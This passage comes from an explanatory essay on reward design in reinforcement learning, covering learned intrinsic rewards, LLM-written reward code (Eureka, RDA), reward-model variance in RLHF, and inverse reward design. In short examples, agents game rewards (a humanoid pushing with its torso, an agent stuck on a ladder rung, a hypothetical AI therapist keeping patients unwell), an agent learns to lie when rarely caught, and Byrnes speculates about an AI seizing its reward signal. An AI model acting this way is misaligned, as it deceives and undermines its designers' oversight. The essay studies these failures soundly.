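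This method fits the reward to the learner, because the outer step measures what that learner does after an update. But it measures the effect of only one update, so it undervalues a reward that makes the agent explore now and perform better much later.

### Rewards for a whole lifetime

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended the outer level to the objective return over a lifetime of many episodes. In each lifetime, a new learner starts with a random policy and receives only the learned reward. The reward network has a memory, so its output can depend on everything that has happened in that lifetime. Calculating a gradient through thousands of updates would take too much memory and time, so the researchers cut the calculation off after a fixed number of updates and trained a second network to estimate the remaining objective return.

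One of their grids contains three objects, A, B and C. In each lifetime, A has a fixed value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C in turn and then keep returning to the better one. It discouraged them from visiting B throughout.

In another grid, A and C exchanged values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each exchange, the learned reward for the agent's current favourite turned negative. This made the policy more random, and the agent adapted faster when the values changed. The randomness helps because, as in the fork example, the inner step is proportional to p(1 − p), so a learner that is almost certain of its choice is slow to change it. The reward network had learned to compensate for this slowness.

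Zheng and colleagues also compared the learned reward with RL², a method that carries over a complete policy with a memory. RL² did better when the agent's actions were the same as in training, because its agents could already move around the grid. An agent with a learned reward has to learn to move around it again in every lifetime.

### Correcting a designer's hint

Designers often have a rough idea of what might help, such as rewarding a car for speed. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the outer level decide how far to trust such a hint. Their internal reward is

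R(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s)·r(s, a) + φ₃(s)·h(s, a)

where r is the objective reward, h is the hint, and the outer level adjusts φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. It can set φ₃ to zero in states where the hint does harm.

The inner learner trains until its policy stops changing, so the outer gradient has to cover the whole of training. Keeping a record of every update would take a lot of memory. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by using only the end point, where the learner's average update Δ is zero. If φ changes slightly, θ must move so that Δ stays at zero:

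∂Δ/∂φ + (∂Δ/∂θ)·(dθ/dφ) = 0, so dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹·(∂Δ/∂φ)

Suppose Δ = 3φ − 2θ. The learner then settles at θ = 1.5φ, and the formula gives the same slope, −(−2)⁻¹ × 3 = 1.5. In a neural network, ∂Δ/∂θ is a very large matrix, so the method approximates its inverse.

The outer level also adjusts the learner's discount factor, with a penalty for large values. This favours rewards that let even a short-sighted learner achieve a high objective return.

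The table shows results for two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole and can score at most 500. The hint rewarded it for copying either a good policy or a bad one. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. There, the hint rewarded the agent either for copying a good policy or simply for moving fast.

| Task and hint | Learned combination | Hint added to objective | Hint used as potential |
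|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good policy | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| CartPole, bad policy | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| MountainCar, good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Only the learned combination did well in all four cases. The last column is not a fair test of ordinary potential-based shaping, because these hints mostly depended on the action and the original theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state. An agent that follows a good hint twice in a row receives γh − h, which is slightly negative, so the shaping discourages the right action.

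A proof by Gupta and colleagues applies to ordinary shaping, which leaves the average policy gradient unchanged and can make estimates of it noisier. Shaping at least changes a Q-learner's starting values, but a basic policy gradient learner does not get even this benefit.

The paper also addresses flaws in the learner. Many policy gradient programs leave a discount term out of their updates, which can produce worse policies. Gupta and colleagues prove that some combination of reward and discount factor would make the flawed update equal to the correct one. They prove a similar result for learners that reuse old data without fully correcting for the change in policy. These proofs show that a suitable reward exists, but they don't guarantee that the method will find it. The CartPole and MountainCar results mainly show that the method can repair a bad hint.

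### Rewards that follow the learner

A reward that is useful early in training may be useless later. At the fork, a reward of η changes θ by 0.25η per step when the robot goes right half the time, but by only 0.01η when it goes right 99 per cent of the time. A teacher that can reward only a few states should therefore move the reward to a fork the robot has not yet mastered.

Devidze develops three methods that differ in how they use the learner's progress. In the first, a teacher designs one reward before training starts. It must preserve the optimal behaviour, reward few states and be informative. In the second, the teacher observes the learner's current policy and keeps redesigning the reward to suit it. In the third, the agent has no teacher and learns its own reward, which it combines with an exploration bonus.

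Devidze tested the second method in a grid of rooms and on a line where the agent has to pick up a key before going to the goal. The learners started with different policies, and the teacher gave them different rewards at different points in training. The comparison rewards did not depend on the learner's policy.

This is the most direct way to fit a reward to a learner, but the teacher has to know the optimal policy and its values. As with the ideal shaping potential, a teacher with this knowledge could copy the policy into the learner. The first two methods therefore make most sense when the teacher can influence the learner only through rewards. The third method doesn't need this knowledge. Devidze tested it with both Q-learning and a policy gradient learner, in worlds with and without states that distract the learner from the goal.

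### Reward code from a language model

A gradient method needs access to the learner's internal calculations. A language model needs only a description of the task and the results of training. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced a search that most later methods follow:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
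2. The system trains a policy with each function and scores the policies by the objective, such as the share of successful attempts.
3. It keeps the best function and writes a report on the training run. The report lists the score and the value of each part of the reward at several points.
4. GPT-4 reads the report and writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and repeated the search five times, training 400 policies per task in total. They tested 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. The final rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on 24 of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent.

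The tasks' designers had tuned the learner's settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But each of Eureka's rewards was the best of hundreds of attempts, and an expert who could train 400 policies might also have found a better reward. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies with each final reward, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

In the first round, GPT-4 can do little more than restate the task in code, because it has no information about how this learner responds to rewards. In later rounds, it can fit the reward to the learner. For example, if the report shows that one part of the reward never rises during training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace that part. Reducing the report to only the score lowered performance by 28.6 per cent on average across nine of the tasks.

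One reason Ma and colleagues give for the report is that the same reward can work well with one algorithm and badly with another. But they used only one algorithm, PPO, with fixed settings for each task, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from fitting the reward to PPO and how much from describing the task better. Some of the best rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones. The human rewards were aids to learning rather than the objective, so this differs from the reversal found in fish-or-bait.

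*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) criticises Eureka for depending on an existing scoring function. This limits a designer who has only a verbal description of the task, but in the optimal reward problem the designer always has a separate score for judging the agent.

### Judging behaviour from video

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replaced the score with a model that can interpret images. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks, grade videos of the trained policy on each subtask and describe what went wrong. GPT-5 then revises the subtasks and the reward code.

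The researchers compared RDA with Eureka, using the same language model, learner and computing budget for both. They tested both methods on 12 tabletop tasks and four tasks for a simulated humanoid. Success is the share of attempts that reach the goal, and alignment is a grade from 0 to 1 for following the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
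|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

One task required a humanoid robot to push a package to a target while keeping contact with it. An early policy succeeded by leaning on the package with the robot's torso. GPT-5 detected this in the video and multiplied the pushing reward by a measure of contact with both hands, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned that reward. Alignment rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, although the robot had been reaching the target almost from the start.

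This revision stated the task more precisely. It did not compensate for a limit in the learner, which could already move the package. Dividing the task into subtasks comes closer to compensating for such limits. It raised success from 0.83 to 1.0, mainly on a task of plugging in a charger. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the learner getting clearer feedback on which actions helped.

The alignment grades came from GPT-4.1, an earlier model from the company that makes GPT-5, so the two may miss some of the same problems. Some failures are also hard to see in a video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two human raters judged from videos whether policies had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on a set of simple robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.26 on a set of humanoid tasks, where success can depend on quantities such as forward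 speed that are hard to judge by eye.

RDA can also start each round of training from the best policy of the previous round. This saves computation, but later rewards then train a learner that already has some skill. Because the rewards are adapted to one learner's progress, the last one might not teach a new learner to do the whole task. A designer who wants to reuse that reward should first test it on an untrained policy.

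### Comparing methods at equal budgets

Papers on these methods use different language models, tasks and amounts of training, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View* compared six published methods on the same tasks with the same budget for training policies. REvolve, which develops several groups of rewards in parallel, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The other five methods performed about equally well.

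The researchers then tested 30 separate design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training when its own internal reward was highest
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- choosing between rewards by task success
- letting the language model see its last four exchanges

The first of these improves the result without changing the reward, so some gains from a reward search don't come from a better reward.

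Next, the researchers tried 24 combinations of choices on four tasks and added the best one to RDA. The new method, ERA-U, has no access to the benchmark score. A second version, ERA-S, ranks candidates by the benchmark's reward. Across 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, ahead of all the published methods. The order stayed the same when the researchers excluded the tasks they had used during development.

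Extra rounds of revision helped less and less. The researchers think this is because most of the programs are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If so, the language model contributes most by choosing which quantities to reward, and the remaining work resembles the weight searches by Sorg and others.

How long a search trains each candidate also affects which reward it selects. *MLREF* trains each candidate for 3,000 epochs (rounds of training), then trains new policies with the winner for 20,000, so its search selects rewards that suit a short lifetime. In fish-or-bait, the best reward for a short life was sometimes the opposite of the best one for a long life. A reward that speeds up early learning may still be good enough later, and a designer can check this by giving the last few candidates the full training time.

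### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Developers also use learned rewards to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. A policy gradient method then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Here the objective reward is people's actual preference, and the reward model supplies the internal reward.

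Benchmarks usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers that a language model is likely to write, the language model has little to learn from, even if the answers are ranked perfectly.

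Suppose a language model is equally likely to give a bad, a fair or a good answer to a question, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these answers as follows:

| Answer | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Good | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly. Model B gets one pair wrong by scoring the bad answer above the fair one. Each update to a softmax policy changes the preference for an answer by the answer's probability times the difference between that answer's score and the average score. With A, the average score is 0.99, so the preference for the good answer rises by 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.003. With B, the average score is 0.433, so it rises by 1/3 × 0.567 = 0.189. After one step of size 1, the average true reward goes from 0.500 to 0.501 with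 A and to 0.547 with B.

The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores over the answers the language model actually writes, which is about 0.00007 for A and 0.16 for B. Most of model A's range separates gibberish from everything else, which doesn't help a language model that already avoids gibberish. Model A would work better for training one that wrote a lot of gibberish.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

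V^(−1/3)

where V is the average variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. A small gradient alone would not prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly once training began. The proof shows that the rates at which the gradient can change are small too.

They also prove that training a language model with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others. This is an extreme case, and the theorem does not imply that inaccuracy is useful. Which reward model works better for training can also depend on the language model.

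Multiplying all the scores by a large number would solve the problem in the example, where the gradient is exact. In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a sample of answers, so multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in the estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the pattern of results.

### Testing accuracy against variance

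To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed to know the true reward, so they used an existing reward model in place of human judges. They trained five new reward models on comparisons labeled by that model. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but had smaller differences between scores. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each of these rewards. Before measuring variance, they put all the rewards on a common scale.

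| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five learned reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59 to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% |

The compressed reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the true reward of the language model's answers much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. During the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. This advantage disappeared in longer training. The gains from the learned models levelled off earlier, and the true reward could fall as the language model began to exploit their errors.

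As in fish-or-bait, the best reward depends on how long the learner can train. If the training run has to be short, a designer may do better with a reward model that gives the likely answers widely spaced scores, even if it ranks some of them wrongly. Accuracy matters more when the run is long.

After one epoch, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, partly because of the compressed reward, which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow. These figures are only a rough guide because the comparison included so few rewards.

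Another experiment used four public reward models to train several language models. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every language model, but its rankings were poor and the true reward did not rise to match. The reward model that led to the highest true reward differed between language models.

Choosing the most accurate reward model is still right for best-of-N, which generates several answers from an unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects which answer is returned, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

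The theory also applies to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and give 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise. If a language model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), as in the fork example. It is 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 1 per cent of the time. The model has much less to learn from on the harder problem, even though the checker is perfectly accurate in both cases. Razin and colleagues suggest that their analysis could help developers choose training problems or design rewards for such tasks.

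## What happens when the learner or the task changes

An optimal reward is the best choice for one agent in one environment over one lifetime, and it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the objective reward only for that combination. If the agent later lives longer, plans further ahead or faces a new task, the same reward can do much worse than the objective reward.

### A million steps of worms

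In the fish-or-bait experiment, the best internal reward for a life of 25,000 steps was positive for eating bait and negative for eating fish. Suppose the designer keeps this reward but the agent lives for a million steps. Sorg did not run this test, so the figures here are estimates based on the earlier rates of 0.04 points per step for eating bait and 0.074 for fishing.

Without fish, an agent could earn at most 0.04 × 1,000,000 = 40,000 points, by eating a worm at every step. An agent that took 12,000 steps to learn to fish would earn 0.074 × 988,000 ≈ 73,000 points.

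| Internal reward | Life of 25,000 steps | Life of 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards worms, punishes fish | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Rewards fish, punishes worms | 960 | 73,100 |
| Objective reward, with the best constant for each lifetime | 1,000 | 72,600 |

Punishing fish earns about 40 points more than encouraging fishing in the short life, but about 33,000 less in the long life. The objective reward comes within 1 per cent of the best result in the long life, though its constant has to change for the agent to explore enough.

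More experience would not correct the mistake, because Q-learning moves towards the best policy for the reward it receives, and here that policy is to eat worms forever. The agent's score would stay at 0.04 points per step, so the designer would discover the loss only by testing another reward.

### Upgrading the agent but not its reward

A stronger agent is not necessarily safer with every reward, even though an agent without limits gains nothing from a special reward. If the designer chooses again for the stronger agent, the new choice is at least as good on average as the old reward, which is still an option, but simply leaving the old reward in place does not guarantee that the stronger agent will do as well as the weaker one.

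In the corridor with the charging dock, the bonus of 0.1 is the best choice for the robot with planning depth 2. If the designer increases the planning depth to 3 and leaves the bonus in place, the robot never docks.

Some rewards still work after a change, as Sorg's rounded weights did in the dark room and the windy world, though the agent stayed the same in both cases.

### Rankings that change with the settings

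In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) measured how well rewards transfer between learners. They used a version of the hungry-thirsty grid with 200-step episodes, where the objective return is the number of steps without hunger. They tested 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, training ten agents for 2,000 episodes on each combination of reward and setting. They also tested 107 human-written rewards with Q-learning and three neural-network learners: PPO, A2C and DDQN (a relative of Q-learning).

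For each pair of settings, they compared the two rankings of the rewards using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Change | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
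| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that, of two randomly chosen rewards, the one that is better in one setting is also better in the other only about 54 per cent of the time.

One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 new runs, agents with this reward averaged about 94,300 steps without hunger at a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99. The starting values in the agent's table may explain the gap. If nearly every step brings −1, the values fall towards −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 when γ is 0.8 and −100 when it is 0.99. An agent whose values start near zero would therefore favour untried actions for much longer at 0.99.

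The low correlations probably overstate the problem for a designer. They include thousands of poor rewards whose order does not matter, and they rely on noisy averages over ten runs. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the first ten runs. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so luck had widened the gap, but it remained large. The best rewards also differed between settings. In 16 of 18 follow-up tests at 1,000 runs each, the best reward for a setting significantly beat one of the top three from another setting.

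For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the objective reward itself.

These results also affect comparisons between algorithms. Suppose a researcher tunes a reward for an algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm and sees the score fall. The component may be useful, or the reward may suit the complete algorithm better. Booth and colleagues therefore advise researchers to define the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as an adjustable setting of the learner. These correspond to the objective reward and the internal reward.

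### Thirty experts and one grid

Most designers refine rewards by trial and error rather than by searching thousands of them. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their most recent reward this way. Eighteen had judged rewards by watching the trained agent, and 13 had changed a reward because the agent stopped improving. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

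Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the hungry-thirsty grid. All had training in reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and received $40, plus $10 if their agent ranked in the top ten. All the available algorithms could learn from the objective reward, yet 97 per cent of the participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

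The researchers tested the participants' rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They called a participant's final reward overfit if a reward that person had tried and rejected did much better with at least one of these algorithms. By this test, 15 of the 22 people they could assess had overfit their reward. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

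The result shows that a reward tuned to one algorithm is a poor one to pass on to someone with a different learner. It doesn't show that the participants chose badly for their own agents, because a designer who will use only one algorithm has good reason to fit the reward to it. Also, to count in this result, a rejected reward had to win with only one of the three algorithms.

A second problem would affect any good learner. The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it collected as much food as the best policy for the objective. 83 per cent of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent passed when food and water were as far apart as possible.

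The main cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed and ignored how rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water forever, even though the scores look reasonable.

A rough calculation shows why. If thirst returns on one step in ten, an agent that stays at the water averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step. If the food is nine steps away and an agent reaches it before getting thirsty, it earns about 2.7 on the way and 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the thirsty walk back. That makes 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and most trips would go worse.

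About 83 per cent of the participants scored situations in this way, while 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of those 30 per cent said it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet their own reward gave 0.5 for it. The study covers only one small task, and participants might have noticed such errors if they had had more than an hour.

### Stuck at the top of the ladder

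A reward for drinking treats a means of getting food as good in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight error of this kind can ruin the result when the agent maximises its reward well.

Their example has three states. The agent waits in the first until a random transition moves it to the second, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay in the second state indefinitely or move to the third, where it receives a large reward before returning to the first.

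Suppose the large reward is 100 and the average wait is 98 steps. A full round then takes 100 steps and brings 99 points, or 0.99 per step. Staying in the second state brings −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the designer gives the agent an internal reward of 5 in the second state because that state leads to the goal. A full round brings an internal reward of 105, or 1.05 per step, but staying in the second state brings 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Any internal reward above about 1.01 for that state has the same effect.

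Marklund and colleagues describe this kind of mistake as a mixture of reward and value:

r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V

Here r is the objective reward, V is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the share of value in the mixture. With the numbers above, a β of just over 2 per cent is enough to trap the agent. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, a large enough final reward and a long enough wait make the best policy for r̂ the worst one for the designer.

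Potential-based shaping avoids this trap, even with V as the potential, because an agent gains nothing by staying in a valuable state.

Rewarding a state because it leads to the designer's goal is dangerous when the agent can easily stay in or revisit that state but can't often return to the goal itself. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained with a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, it may keep asking for one-minute exercises, because a cured patient would stop coming.

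Rewards learned from human choices are especially prone to this mistake. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a person comparing two short clips of a robot looking for treasure. The robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, but the person prefers the one where it gets closer. The usual learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip, so it assigns reward to getting closer itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of single steps, the method can learn the value of each state instead of its reward. A possible remedy is to include the value of the clip's last state in the model of human choice and learn rewards and values together.

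The theorem about small mixtures covers only the three-state example and assumes an agent that fully maximises its reward. A weaker agent may benefit from being rewarded for means to the goal, as the hungry-thirsty agent did from a small penalty for thirst. The designer has to check the reward again when the agent becomes good enough to find a profitable loop.

### Leaving a margin for error

A designer can also choose a reward that still works if the agent differs slightly from the one expected. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader who adds rewards to the environment of a follower with its own goals. For example, a company might set up fake computers on its network to lure a hacker away from the real ones.

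In one example, the follower can walk to a goal worth 3 points or a goal worth 2. The leader can place up to 1 extra point on the way to the goal worth 2, and benefits only if the follower passes that spot. If the leader places the whole point there, both routes are worth 3, so the plan works only if the follower happens to choose the route with the added point.

With a larger budget, the leader could place 1.1 points there. The second route would then be better by 0.1, and the follower would still take it even if it saw the extra reward as slightly less than 1.1. Wu and colleagues call this an interior-point allocation, because small changes to the reward in any direction leave the follower's best response the same. They prove that such an allocation exists if the leader can get the best possible result without spending the whole budget.

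They also consider a follower that makes mistakes, choosing worse policies less often the more they cost. If the leader uses an optimal interior-point allocation, it keeps at least this fraction of its expected payoff:

1 − 2τ·log|A| / (b·(1 − γ))

Here τ measures how irrational the follower is, |A| is the number of actions, and b is the gap between the follower's best payoff and the next best payoff from a fixed policy. With five actions, γ = 0.9, τ = 0.01 and b = 1, the leader keeps at least 68 per cent. If b is 0.1 instead, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

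The corridor's bonus of 0.01 has such a margin. The agent would gain from stepping back to collect it again only if the bonus were above about 0.02, so it still works if the designer's figures are slightly wrong.

In tests that included network defence, Wu and colleagues' method was more robust than the standard one in every case and needed only a reasonable amount of computation. However, their guarantee for an irrational follower is useful only if the follower is nearly optimal, so it doesn't help with a Q-learner that dies before it learns to fish, which is not making small, random mistakes. A margin protects against small differences between agents, but lengthening an agent's lifetime from 25,000 steps to a million requires a new reward.

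### A reward as evidence

The methods so far rely on the designer to notice when a reward no longer fits. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives part of this job to the agent. The agent treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

Suppose a designer trains a robot on grass and dirt, rewarding it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which the designer never considered. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through. But no training environment contained lava, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour during training. The robot can therefore work out that its reward contains no information about lava.

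Let w̃ be the reward the designer wrote, w* what the designer really wants, and M̃ the training environment. The model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β·E[return under w* | agent uses w̃ in M̃])

The designer is therefore more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in training. The number β now measures the designer's skill. The robot combines this model with its prior beliefs to calculate the probability of each possible w*. An exact calculation would require the robot to plan with every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. One treats the behaviour that w̃ produces in training as expert demonstrations.

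The robot then plans cautiously. It draws several possible versions of w* and scores each step of a route by the version that gives that step the lowest reward.

The researchers tested this in simulated grids. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of each test map. Robots that used the method entered lava much less often than those that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. The task was harder when the designer's reward relied on a classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

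Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, just as it avoids lava.

### Inferring the aim behind a deliberate distortion

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their problem with the optimal reward problem. In their problem, the reward differs from the objective because the designer, not the agent, is limited and makes mistakes. Their calculations assume that the designer expected a nearly optimal agent.

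That assumption causes trouble when a designer has deliberately rewarded something unwanted to help a weak learner. Suppose an agent has the reward that punishes fish, and initially thinks it equally likely that the designer values a fish at 1 or considers fish harmful and values one at −1. A worm is worth 0.04 either way. For simplicity, suppose also that the designer could choose only between a reward that leads to eating worms and one that leads to fishing. The agent lives for 20,000 steps, and β = 0.01.

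If the agent assumes that the designer expected perfect behaviour, it will infer that a designer who valued fish could have earned 1,480 points from fishing but chose a reward that earns 800 from worms. Such a designer would make that choice with probability 1/(1 + e^6.8), or about 0.1 per cent, while a designer who considered fish harmful would almost certainly make it. The agent therefore becomes 99.9 per cent sure that fish are harmful, which is wrong.

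If the agent knows that the designer was choosing a reward for a Q-learner that needs 12,000 steps to learn to fish, the estimated return from fishing is only 590 points. A designer who valued fish would then have chosen the worm reward 89 per cent of the time. The agent therefore assigns a 47 per cent probability to the designer valuing fish, so it has learned almost nothing about what the designer values and has good reason to ask.

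The general definition of inverse reward design allows for this, because it includes a model of the agent the designer had in mind. That model has to describe the old learner, including its lifetime, exploration rate and planning depth, even if a much stronger agent makes the inference. The inference also requires the set of rewards the designer could have chosen.

It also needs a realistic model of the designer's mistakes. The formula assumes that serious mistakes are rare, but the participants in the study by Booth and colleagues shared a systematic habit of scoring each situation separately. The study does support the basic idea, because many of its rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) starts from the observation that practitioners often keep revising a reward until they get the behaviour they want. An agent could learn more about the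 designer's aim from the rejected and final versions together than from the final one alone.

If the designer can state the objective, it is simpler to store it alongside the internal reward. A stronger agent, or the person upgrading the agent, can then read the objective directly. Inferring the objective is useful mainly when nobody has written it down.

### Byrnes's case for a research field

Byrnes considers a future in which the learner is very powerful and nobody can write down the objective. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he argues that human-level AI may eventually come from reinforcement learning agents that work more like brains than like today's language models. He believes that such an agent with the wrong reward would not care whether people live or die, and that no one knows what the right reward is.

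He uses lying to illustrate the difficulty. A penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one, because the reward can respond only to lies that someone or something detects.

The effect of a penalty for lying depends on the learner. Suppose a lie adds 0.2 to an agent's reward and getting caught subtracts 1. An agent that gets caught 90 per cent of the time loses 0.7 per lie on average, so it learns to be honest. If a more capable agent gets caught only 10 per cent of the time, it gains 0.1 per lie.

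Byrnes thinks the human brain may offer clues, because its built-in rewards, such as pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry, sometimes also lead to compassion and respect for social norms. He wants researchers to find out how. He says neuroscientists interested in AI have mostly studied how the brain learns from rewards and neglected the rewards themselves.

As evidence, Byrnes contrasts a person who learns to drive in about 30 hours with the 15 years and billions of dollars spent on self-driving cars. One commenter replies that drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that people have been redesigning cars and roads around human abilities for over a century. Another agrees and suggests that the reward function is not the main reason for the gap. These replies weaken the comparison but don't affect the argument about lying.

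Another commenter thinks the proposal also applies to language models. Developers already train them with rewards based on written principles, which another model interprets. The commenter says alignment researchers mostly study the effects of the few existing reward schemes and seldom try others.

In another discussion of the post, a reader asks how the proposal relates to methods that infer what people want from their behaviour. Byrnes says the new field should include these methods, but doubts they solve the problems he worries about most. If an agent builds its own model of the world, that model may have no labelled part for humans or human values. The agent might seize control of its own reward signal, and once it had learned all it could from people, it might no longer have a reason to defer to them. Byrnes also suspects that the most powerful agents would be incompatible with these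 methods, and is not confident that a superhuman AI would be safe if it wanted whatever one person wants at the moment.

The reward searches in Sorg's work cannot answer Byrnes's question because they need an objective return to compare candidate rewards. They also rely on observing failures, which is acceptable when a simulated bird goes hungry but not when one failure could be catastrophic.

### Stay close to the objective, or fit and revise

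In their widely used textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. The million-step estimate supports this advice, as does the three-state example, where a small reward for the means led to the worst possible result. A reward close to the objective also becomes more suitable as the learner improves, and designers don't need to record which learner it was for.

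But following this advice can make a weak agent perform very badly. In Sorg's unseen-food experiment, for example, the agent with the objective reward did far worse than one that acted at random. As Booth and colleagues point out, Sutton and Barto depart from their own rule in the same textbook. They give one agent a bonus that grows with the time since it last tried an action.

The alternative is to fit the reward to the agent and revise it whenever the agent or the task changes. Van Roy makes a related case for agents that keep learning about the reward while they act. For example, when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, the genie could have asked whether he meant his food too.

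To revise the reward, someone has to keep the objective reward and test against it. For the agent that eats worms, the designer could simulate 200 lives of a million steps with the old reward and 200 with the objective reward. That would take 400 million steps, less than a thousandth of the roughly 600 billion that the original search would need at 200 lives per reward. The designer would find the missing 33,000 points if they also adjusted the constant in the objective reward.

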